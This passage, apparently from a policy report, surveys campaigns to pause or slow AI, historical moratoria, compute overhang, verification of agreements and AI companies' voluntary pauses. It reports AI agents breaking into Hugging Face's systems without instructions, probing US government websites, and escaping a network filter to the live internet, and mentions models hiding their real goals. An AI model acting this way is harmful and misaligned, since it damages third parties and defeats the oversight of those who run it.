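Kingsnorth has little affection for safety advocates. He called Yudkowsky a "mad Silicon Valley eccentric" who wants to bomb the data centers of countries that develop AI. Yudkowsky actually argued in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike if a country violated an international moratorium. That proposal is still frightening, but it would leave the use of force to governments enforcing an agreement, as arms control sometimes does.

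Kingsnorth launched the campaign *Writers Against AI* in early 2026. He asks writers to pledge that they won't use AI in their writing, won't support writers who do, and will support people whose work is entirely human-made. He doesn't ask for a law, a moratorium or a treaty. A safety advocate could correctly say that the campaign does nothing to stop a dangerous model, but it achieves its own purpose each time someone writes a book without AI.

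In Mere Orthodoxy, the Christian writer Ian Harber objects that this kind of abstinence treats AI as one thing. He agrees that pastors shouldn't let AI write their sermons and that people shouldn't replace therapists or friends with it. But the newer AI agents mostly edit spreadsheets, organize files and write code, which he considers machine work. He describes an acquaintance with no programming experience who built a product in four days for $350, instead of the usual six months and $50,000. Harber hopes such tools will leave people more time for family, church and neighbors, though employers could just as easily use the saved time to demand more work. His argument supports keeping some spaces free of AI rather than refusing it entirely.

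No statement by Kingsnorth on pacing turned up either. The Christian magazine Touchstone reprinted his essay *Against the Machine*, which is about refusing the temptation to make gods or become them, in its November/December issue. Anyone who regards superintelligence as a false god has little reason to care whether companies take two years or four to build it.

### The Luddite revival

The labor critics start with wages. *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, Nichols's early 2026 article in The Nation, defends the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. These workers had used machines all their lives and began breaking them only after employers and the government had rejected their petitions for living wages and protection. The government eventually sent 12,000 troops to stop them. Nichols quotes William King, who complained in a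 newspaper in 1829, "I am working a machine which I know will starve me." King argued that a worker whose machine produced as much as a thousand men should enjoy what a thousand men would produce.

Proof that AI is controllable would not answer this objection, but a fair division of the gains might. If workers owned the AI systems that replaced them, or received most of the profits, King would have had much less to complain about. Kingsnorth, who also calls himself a Luddite, would have just as much to complain about, since he writes that he doesn't much care about jobs, even his own.

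The labor critics want measures that give workers bargaining power. Nichols praises the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit studios' use of AI, and supports Sanders's call for a data center moratorium. Sanders, who insisted that he was not a Luddite, said the moratorium was needed "to slow it down" and let democracy catch up. A moratorium is well suited to giving workers bargaining power because legislators can offer to lift it in exchange for protections.

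Brian Merchant, the journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a 2023 history of the Luddites, also wants people to reclaim the name. "We should be Luddites," he wrote in Time, in a passage that Nichols quotes. This doesn't mean that Merchant supports a pause. The Luddites fought over particular machines in particular workplaces, and someone could follow their example by bargaining over how an employer uses AI. A search found nothing by Merchant on the 2026 pacing plans, which came after Nichols's article.

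### Critics of present harms

A third group of critics objects to what AI companies are already doing. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors were unhappy about this and replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from worker exploitation, data theft and growing corporate power. They wanted governments to require transparency and make companies responsible for what their products do.

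Events since then have weakened part of this argument, because AI agents have broken into another company's systems without instructions, whether or not those agents should be called minds. But the attack on Hugging Face also fits the statement's main claim, that harm from AI follows from what people and companies do, since OpenAI had chosen to weaken its models' safeguards for the test.

Gebru has also objected to attempts to build general AI. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible. Following this advice would rule out nearly every frontier model, which is close to what PauseAI wants, though Gebru and Torres argue from ordinary engineering standards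 and the concentration of power rather than from fear of a superintelligence.

AI Now prefers restrictions on particular uses of AI and on data centers. Its 2019 annual report called for a ban on emotion-recognition software in important decisions about people's lives, years before the EU banned some uses of it. Its 2026 guide to data centers recommends state or regional moratoriums.

By autumn, other critics were attacking the slowdown campaign's basic premise. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Hedges (2026), introducing an October interview with the historian Jill Lepore in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, located the greatest danger in the "military-contracting capitalists" behind AI. Ball's claim is doubtful, since MIRI was warning about superintelligence long before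 OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but Ball could still be right that companies benefit from the story. Hedges's complaint would fully apply even if developers proved they could control AI, because a perfectly obedient AI would do whatever its owners wanted.

### Positions on each measure

In the table, "none found" means that a search turned up no published statement; the person or group may still have a view. Most of the texts predate September 2026, which partly explains why so few address pacing.

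| Who | Limits on use | Data center bans | Pacing | General halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Wants approval before deployment (PauseAI) | Supports local control over construction (Dispatches) | None found | For (PauseAI) |
| MIRI | Too late if the model already exists (Scher and colleagues) | None found on local bans | None found on the 2026 plans | For, worldwide (Scher and colleagues) |
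| ControlAI | None found | None found | None found | For a ban on superintelligence of at least 20 years (*A Narrow Path*) |
| Supporters of conditional pauses | May backfire if training continues (Karnofsky) | Would stop new AI hardware if everyone agreed (Karnofsky) | Small steps with pauses between them; none found on the 2026 plans (Karnofsky) | For, if everyone agreed (Karnofsky) |
| AI Futures Project | None found | None found | Right direction, but not enough (Lifland) | Pause research now, then negotiate (Lifland) |
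| Paul Kingsnorth | Personal refusal (Kingsnorth) | Futile unless people see differently (Sayers) | None found | None found |
| John Nichols | Praises writers who fought studios' use of AI (Nichols) | For a moratorium (Nichols) | Wants AI slowed by a moratorium; none found on companies' plans (Nichols) | None found |
| Brian Merchant | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| AI Now | For a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions (2019 report) | For state or regional moratoriums (AI Now Institute) | None found | None found |
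| Gebru and Bender | Hold companies responsible for their products (2023 statement) | None found | None found | Rejected the reasoning of the 2023 letter (2023 statement) |

Some safety advocates and some critics of technology support limits on data centers, but they may want different things from the same vote. PauseAI's American branch backs local control as part of a campaign to gain time, while Nichols wants to make companies negotiate.

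### Attempts at an alliance

PauseAI's American branch tries to work with almost anyone who wants AI restricted. Holly Elmore, who leads it, argued in the 2023 debate that safety advocates relied too much on quiet work with companies and regulators when much of the public already disliked AI. By 2026 the branch had affiliated groups in 32 US cities and welcomed interest from politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. Elmore told Dispatches that a pause is "agnostic" about whether anyone could ever safely resume development. This makes alliances easier, because people who hope development resumes in five years can support a pause alongside people who hope it never does.

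*What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a more ambitious plan. It observes that companies need four things to make AI more powerful, and that a different community already objects to how they get each one. These communities could keep their own worldviews and act at the same time:

| What companies need | Who could restrict it now | Long-term goal |
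|---|---|---|
| Data | Artists, writers and privacy advocates, through lawsuits | No machine takes data from people without their consent |
| Work | Unions, through contracts | No machine learns more than one job, and only with workers' consent |
| Uses | Auditors with the power to block unsafe products | No machine acts where people live unless local people have tested it and steer it |
| Hardware | Communities harmed by AI's use of energy and its pollution | No machine has more computing power than its specific purpose needs |

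Each community could support its own part without believing in superintelligence, but together the four long-term goals would amount to a general halt. The rule against an AI learning more than one job would alone outlaw ChatGPT and every other general-purpose model. The post accepts this and concludes that AI can be paused indefinitely.

Results so far suggest that the short-term actions fall far short of the long-term goals. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, including four by Kingsnorth. He called it the largest copyright settlement in American history but also "peanuts", since investors valued the company at nearly $350 billion. The settlement, about 0.4 percent of that valuation, compensated authors but did not stop Anthropic from training models. Campaigns against data centers have stopped some from being built, but developers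 can often build elsewhere. The plan depends on each community winning far more than it has so far, and on all of them winning at about the same time.

The "Stop the AI Race" march, by contrast, made a single demand. On July 11, 2026, protesters walked from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters, calling on the head of every major AI company to publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, estimated the crowd in the low hundreds and described it as goofy and polite, with a marching band. The march took place the same week that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, which was not yet public knowledge.

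Sloan joined the march because its demand was clear and companies could conceivably meet it, and would not have joined one against AI in general. Sloan doesn't want to outlaw language models, and thinks businesses and researchers could spend decades making use of the ones that exist. But the narrow demand left out much of what the critics care about, since a company could agree to it in full and still sell AI companions to teenagers.

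Anthropic's conditional statement in June had already come close to meeting the marchers' demand. In September, leaders of other companies supported slowing down, but this fell short of the demand because they did not promise to pause.

### What each side fears from the other

Safety advocates have reason to worry about their more confrontational allies, because a movement that accepts everyone who dislikes AI has little control over who represents it. Stop AI, a small group that broke away from PauseAI to practice civil disobedience, welcomes people who care about jobs, creativity, the environment or human survival. Its members say they are committed to nonviolence. In November 2025 they called the police about one of their leaders, who had attacked a colleague and whose behavior alarmed them, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Dispatches laments that the episode gave defenders of AI an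 easy way to portray their opponents as violent extremists.

Critics worry that safety advocates flatter the companies they want to restrain. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that the industry's prophets present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. A government that believes this may concentrate power further by giving a few companies more authority over AI. The objection applies more to Amodei, who wants to keep building, than to MIRI, which wants every company to stop. But even MIRI's proposal would eventually leave superintelligence to one globally monitored project, and critics could reasonably ask who would run it.

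Some people who fear AI also think giving it up permanently would be dangerous. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but it puts the chance that a world without AI ends in death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 percent, partly because of engineered diseases. It therefore supports short, carefully designed pauses but treats a permanent ban as a disaster. These numbers are guesses, and the second is particularly hard to support. Still, anyone who accepts them would hesitate to join a coalition whose other members want a permanent pause.

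Critics of technology worry about what would happen if researchers solved the control problem during a pause. Many safety advocates would drop their objections to resuming development, and companies would have AI reliable enough to replace workers everywhere. The critics would then lose their best-funded and most technically expert allies just when employers had the most to gain from AI.

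## Whether limited restrictions hold, leak or become permanent

Allies who win a restriction together may want it to end at different times, and it may not last as long as any of them hope. The restricted activity can move somewhere the rule doesn't apply, or legislators can keep renewing a pause they meant to be brief. Chips and methods also accumulate while a restriction is in force. Governments and scientists have tried to stop other technologies, with mixed results.

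### Leakage between places, firms and uses

*Leakage* is the movement of restricted activity to a place, firm or use that the restriction doesn't cover. It happens, for example, when a developer refused by one county builds in the next, or when an Illinois patient confides in a general chatbot.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some still get there. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. That would be roughly 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each that Scher and colleagues give. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smuggling that is small compared with the whole market could therefore supply a large secret training run,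 if someone could gather the chips and power them unnoticed.

Trained models leak more easily than chips. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the best open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that continues, a rule that applies only to companies selling a service will keep people from a given capability for about a year before they can run something similar at home.

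### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) products between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law declared a moratorium. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Those rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a GM sweet corn for import. The halt therefore ended on roughly the terms its supporters had set. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delays had broken trade rules.

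But planting hardly resumed. The only GM crop that European farmers have grown commercially on any scale since then is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Most of it grows in Spain. In 2010 the EU approved one more crop for planting, a potato grown for starch. Its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina.

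Some regions wanted bans of their own. Upper Austria drafted one in 2003, but the Commission rejected it, and the EU's highest court upheld the rejection in 2007. Ten regions had meanwhile formed a GMO-free network, which grew to dozens of members with little legal power. In March 2015 the EU let governments ban planting for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that a crop was dangerous. By October, 17 countries had opted out, along with four regions in two others.

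Farmers elsewhere planted more, and the world's GM cropland grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. European farmers feed their animals imported soy, most of it GM, and the meat needs no GM label. So the restriction worked for people who wanted to keep modified plants out of local fields, but not for those who thought the technology dangerous wherever people used it. It did have some influence abroad, as when Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

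A regional limit on AI would probably leak more than Europe's limits on GM crops. Maize grows in the open and an inspector can test it cheaply, whereas a person in a restricted region can use a model running on another continent without anyone noticing. European farmers could also do without GM seed fairly easily because it offered them only modest savings, while a country that gave up frontier AI might give up far more money and military power. But a large market could influence foreign AI developers as it influenced Monsanto, particularly if a developer would rather change its model for everyone than maintain a separate version for Europe.

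### Exemptions for narrow AI

Most proposals for a halt exempt narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans. The exemption preserves many of AI's benefits but gives developers a reason to call their systems narrow. Suppose a company trains a large model on medical research and says it is for discovering drugs. To be useful, the model has to read papers, write code and plan experiments. Those skills would also help it do AI research, so an inspector would have to decide whether a medical purpose was enough to exempt it.

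PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that a powerful narrow model might develop general abilities. It deliberately leaves "narrow" undefined and bases the limits on a model's size, training computation and expected capabilities, on the grounds that nearly all narrow models are small enough to escape the limits. This avoids disputes over which models count as narrow, but not over expected capabilities, because a developer who wants to train a model has an incentive to predict that it will be weak.

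The moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, shows how far governments can stretch an exemption. It let them license whaling for research. Japan licensed the killing of hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic, and the meat was sold. Australia sued in 2010, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan began a smaller research program the following year. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

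A similar dispute arose over EU law on GM crops. The law exempts plants mutated by older methods, such as radiation, and supporters of gene editing argued that edited plants qualified too. The EU's highest court disagreed in 2018, limiting the exemption to methods with a long safety record. Courts can therefore close a loophole, but the whaling case took almost four years, long enough for an AI company to train several generations of models before losing in court.

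### Three temporary stops and how they ended

| Stop | Scope | Duration | Compliance | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing, 1958 | All tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Almost three years | Held until the Soviet Union resumed testing, apart from tiny secret American experiments | Collapsed in 1961; a 1963 treaty permanently banned all but underground tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment, by voluntary agreement among scientists | About seven months | No known violations | A conference replaced it with safety rules, which regulators later relaxed |
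| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Just over three years | Officials exempted 10 of 21 affected projects | Case-by-case review from December 2017 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. These experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force and was narrower than the ban that AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes, which covers all recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

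Conditions in 1974 were unusually favorable to a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Relatively few laboratories could do them, and most depended on public grants. Scientists built their careers by publishing, so they had little to gain from keeping results secret. Compliance became harder once money was at stake. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard team to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. Frontier AI is more like the insulin race than recombinant DNA research in 1974. It has few leading developers, but they keep their best methods secret and have billions of dollars at stake.

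The pause on gain-of-function research was easy to enforce because the government only had to stop paying. It didn't bind private funders or other countries, and a similar measure would barely affect AI companies, which pay for their own training. The pause also applied only if officials could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. In 2016 the NIH asked whether it covered a project on bat coronaviruses that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was running with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, partly because the original virus was not known to infect people. The NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if the modified viruses grew much faster than the original. An AI pause that depended on expected capabilities would require a similar judgment.

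The dispute continued after that pause ended. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research again while officials wrote a new policy.

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it involved rival powers with secret programs. The United States offered to stop testing for a year, and the three nuclear powers then kept extending the pause. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. American scientists secretly ran dozens of experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and their government decided these did not count as tests. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever.

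The lasting ban came two years later, in a 1963 treaty that covered only tests each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and both went on testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could face a similar division, because rivals might be able to detect enormous training runs from satellite images and electricity use, but research on algorithms would be much easier to hide.

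### Could an AI pause last forever?

During the 2023 debate among safety advocates, one opponent of a long pause estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it outright, keep renewing a temporary ban, or set standards too strict for anyone to meet.

The opponent's main example of a renewed ban was Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the phase-out only months before Fukushima, so the moratorium mostly returned it to an older policy. Whaling is a clearer case, because the International Whaling Commission planned to review its moratorium by 1990 and the moratorium is still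 in force.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a political reason to expect extensions. The coalition that won the ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it will probably have less money and influence. Some people also worry that an AI model could hide its real goals even from close examination. If legislators required proof that this wasn't happening, they might never be able to lift the pause.

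The opponent also worried that keeping AI paused for several decades might require something close to a worldwide police state if training keeps getting cheaper. A government might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, and one uncooperative country could undermine the pause, just as tax havens undermine corporate taxes.

One reply was that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted that much surveillance, so a pause that became too hard to enforce would end. Another reply was that safety advocates do want indefinite limits on dangerous systems but would allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. PauseAI would state in advance what must happen before development resumes and would restrict only the largest general models.

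PauseAI's reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because it would end a pause only once developers can build provably safe AI. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would protect better against an accidental permanent ban, because supporters would have to keep winning votes. It would also let development resume if those votes failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

A restriction can also both leak and last. GM crops stayed out of most European fields for decades while farmers elsewhere increasingly planted them. An AI pause in one country could similarly last while development continued elsewhere, and that country would lose the benefits of frontier AI without becoming much safer from it.

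### Compute overhang

A pause might also end in a sudden jump. Suppose all governments ban frontier training for five years, but companies keep improving chips and researchers keep improving methods:

1. PauseAI quotes an estimate by Nora Belrose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. After five years, a dollar buys four times as much.
2. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the operations needed for a given result 243-fold over the same period.
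3. When the ban ends, a developer can spend the same amount as before and train a model that would originally have cost 4 × 243, or 972, times as much.
4. Without the ban, developers would have made these gains gradually, and people could have studied each generation of models. After the ban, much of the improvement could arrive within months.

This stored-up potential is called *compute overhang*. In the example, most of it comes from better methods. Stopping only research would reduce the jump from 972-fold to fourfold, while stopping only chip improvements would reduce it to 243-fold.

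PauseAI calls overhang a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that it is unlikely. It would also pause relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, though it concedes that software is harder to trace than hardware. It says nobody should resume development, with old chips or new ones, until people know how to build AI safely. That condition would help if the pause ended as planned, but if the pause collapsed because one country suspected another of cheating, developers could start using the accumulated chips and algorithms before anyone knew how to build AI safely. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 shows how quickly a government can act when a moratorium fails.

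AI Impacts looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which something external stopped progress and faster growth followed. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the land speed record while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years but didn't quite catch up with the earlier trend.

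AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare partly because a ban drives away investors and skilled workers, and partly because suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. Both effects would be weaker in a pause that let people keep using existing AI, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would. Chipmakers would still have many customers who would pay for faster and cheaper chips.

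Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit gradually. If they raised it tenfold at a time and let researchers study the new models for six months after each increase, the roughly thousandfold gain in the example would arrive in three steps. The agreement would have to survive while its members were loosening it, which is when each has most reason to fear that another will move first.

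### How a fixed cap erodes

A limit can weaken even if everyone obeys it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark had fallen about 13-fold a year. Suppose governments cap spending at $100,000 per project to prevent a dangerous result that now costs $1.69 million. At that rate, the result would cost $130,000 after one year, still above the cap, and $10,000 after two, when any project could achieve it without breaking the rule.

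The real decline slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The figure also combines better hardware, better methods and lower prices, including competitive price cuts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed about threefold of it to better algorithms.

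Both studies measured the cost of running models, but most proposed caps limit the operations used to train them. Barnett cites estimates that the number of training operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies these rates, and the 13-fold rate for comparison, to a result that now takes 100 times as many operations as a cap allows.

| Yearly fall | Fall after two years | Time until the result fits under the cap |
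|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | 169-fold | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 1.1 years |

At the slow end of this range, governments could review a cap every year or two, but at the fast end, a cap could be obsolete before they finished negotiating its replacement.

A pause might slow the decline in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency improvements help mainly in very large training runs, and concluded that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could substantially slow the discovery of new methods. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a long-term limit might lead people to develop methods that make better use of small runs. Those methods would weaken a cap fastest. Barnett warns that if one consumer graphics card could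 eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably stop being feasible.

### Checking compliance

Governments that agree to a pause need to know whether others are keeping to it. Chips are the easiest to check, because most pass through a few factories and large data centers. But some governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers, even if they are hiding nothing there. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many sites, each too small to need monitoring.

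Research is harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check it but doesn't settle which research to restrict. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, which might expose a secret program that was recruiting but would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Several weak checks might together be enough to verify an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and notes that researchers have said little about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cheating by well-resourced governments but assumes that leaders strongly want to cooperate, which isn't true of the US or Chinese government in late 2026.

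Barnett's most encouraging precedent is START, the series of nuclear arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Inspectors can count missiles and watch a country destroy them, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a country has deleted every copy of an AI model. This is another reason to act before a model is trained.

Even good inspections help only if a government has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so cheating gets faster.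 Two years into the pause, a follower that began cheating could catch up in less than six months.

As this window shrinks, each country has to pay for closer monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real country. Still, a pause lasting five years or more would need much cheaper monitoring, or limits on new chips so that the window shrinks more slowly. Chip limits would make the pause more expensive for everyone who wanted to use the AI it still allowed.

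## How the press and the public received companies' self-restraint

A company can stop work on its own without a treaty or inspectors, but outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. They usually can't see the work that stopped, so they have to judge by what the company said about it, what it kept selling, and sometimes what it lost by stopping. The table lists four cases in which a company held something back although no law required it to.

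| Case | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the full model | Almost nine months | Research, and publication of smaller versions |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sale of the model | About nine weeks, until a similar model with more safeguards went on sale | Training, sales of other models, and access for selected organizations |
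| OpenAI's first pause, announced August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Work on less capable models |

In the first two cases, the companies limited who could use a finished model. Only OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 interrupted training, the stage that advocates of a halt care about most.

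### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new. Researchers normally published such models in full, but OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam, and published a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August. When it published the full model on November 5, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

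When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, the Guardian ran a headline saying the model might be "too dangerous to release", and people kept repeating the phrase. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of hype, partly because reporters had tried the full model before most researchers could examine it. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The restriction had therefore delayed a determined imitator by about six months.

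Withholding the full GPT-2 model lost OpenAI very little money, because it had no language model on sale in 2019, and brought it a great deal of attention in a year when it was raising funds. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. That timing is consistent with the accusation that the decision was marketing but doesn't prove it, and OpenAI had openly called the decision an experiment in how to publish this kind of research.

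Skeptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a model dangerous. It's a fair reminder that such warnings can be wrong, but the comparison is limited because people feared that GPT-2 would write convincing lies, not that it would break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were involved in the GPT-2 decision, later helped found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The program was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable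 tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

Some people took Anthropic's warning about its model seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the model. Others suspected a sales pitch, or thought the company was mainly protecting itself.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives reasons for both reactions. Its review of the public evidence found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic therefore had reason to worry, though the advance was not necessarily as large as the most alarmed coverage implied.

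The restriction lasted until June 9, when Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered that foreign users be cut off, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had been too cautious in April.

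The same Axios article says that Anthropic's June essay on self-improving AI "called for a global pause in AI development", but the essay asked for the option to pause. Anthropic didn't stop training. Readers who learned of the essay from that sentence could reasonably have thought Anthropic was hypocritical for releasing new models afterwards.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI disclosed its first pause gradually. In early August its staff told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security. On August 7 it told Axios that it would slow the release of Astra, an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It published the full statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on August 18.

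By then, the main pause was over. OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. It is unclear whether the run on hold was the one OpenAI began on August 28.

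Forlini writes that before the pause, OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level. It stopped many Astra tasks but continued some training and evaluation in environments that met stricter security requirements.

On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The company had a reasonable case for doing so, since it had written most of the document in 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But a company that may rewrite its rules just as a model reaches the limit is not very tightly bound by them. Anthropic had already retreated from its own pledge to halt, so outsiders had reason to watch whether OpenAI's new rules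 would be weaker.

### Eleven days in September

The second, broader pause followed a failure on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further.

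OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The Associated Press headline, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), linked the two events, and readers could easily conclude that the agents' behavior on those websites was the reason for the pause. But in its own report, OpenAI attributed the pause to a September 20 gap in its network controls.

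Condon quotes OpenAI as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expecting to "hit pause" again. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI said it was still working towards this goal.

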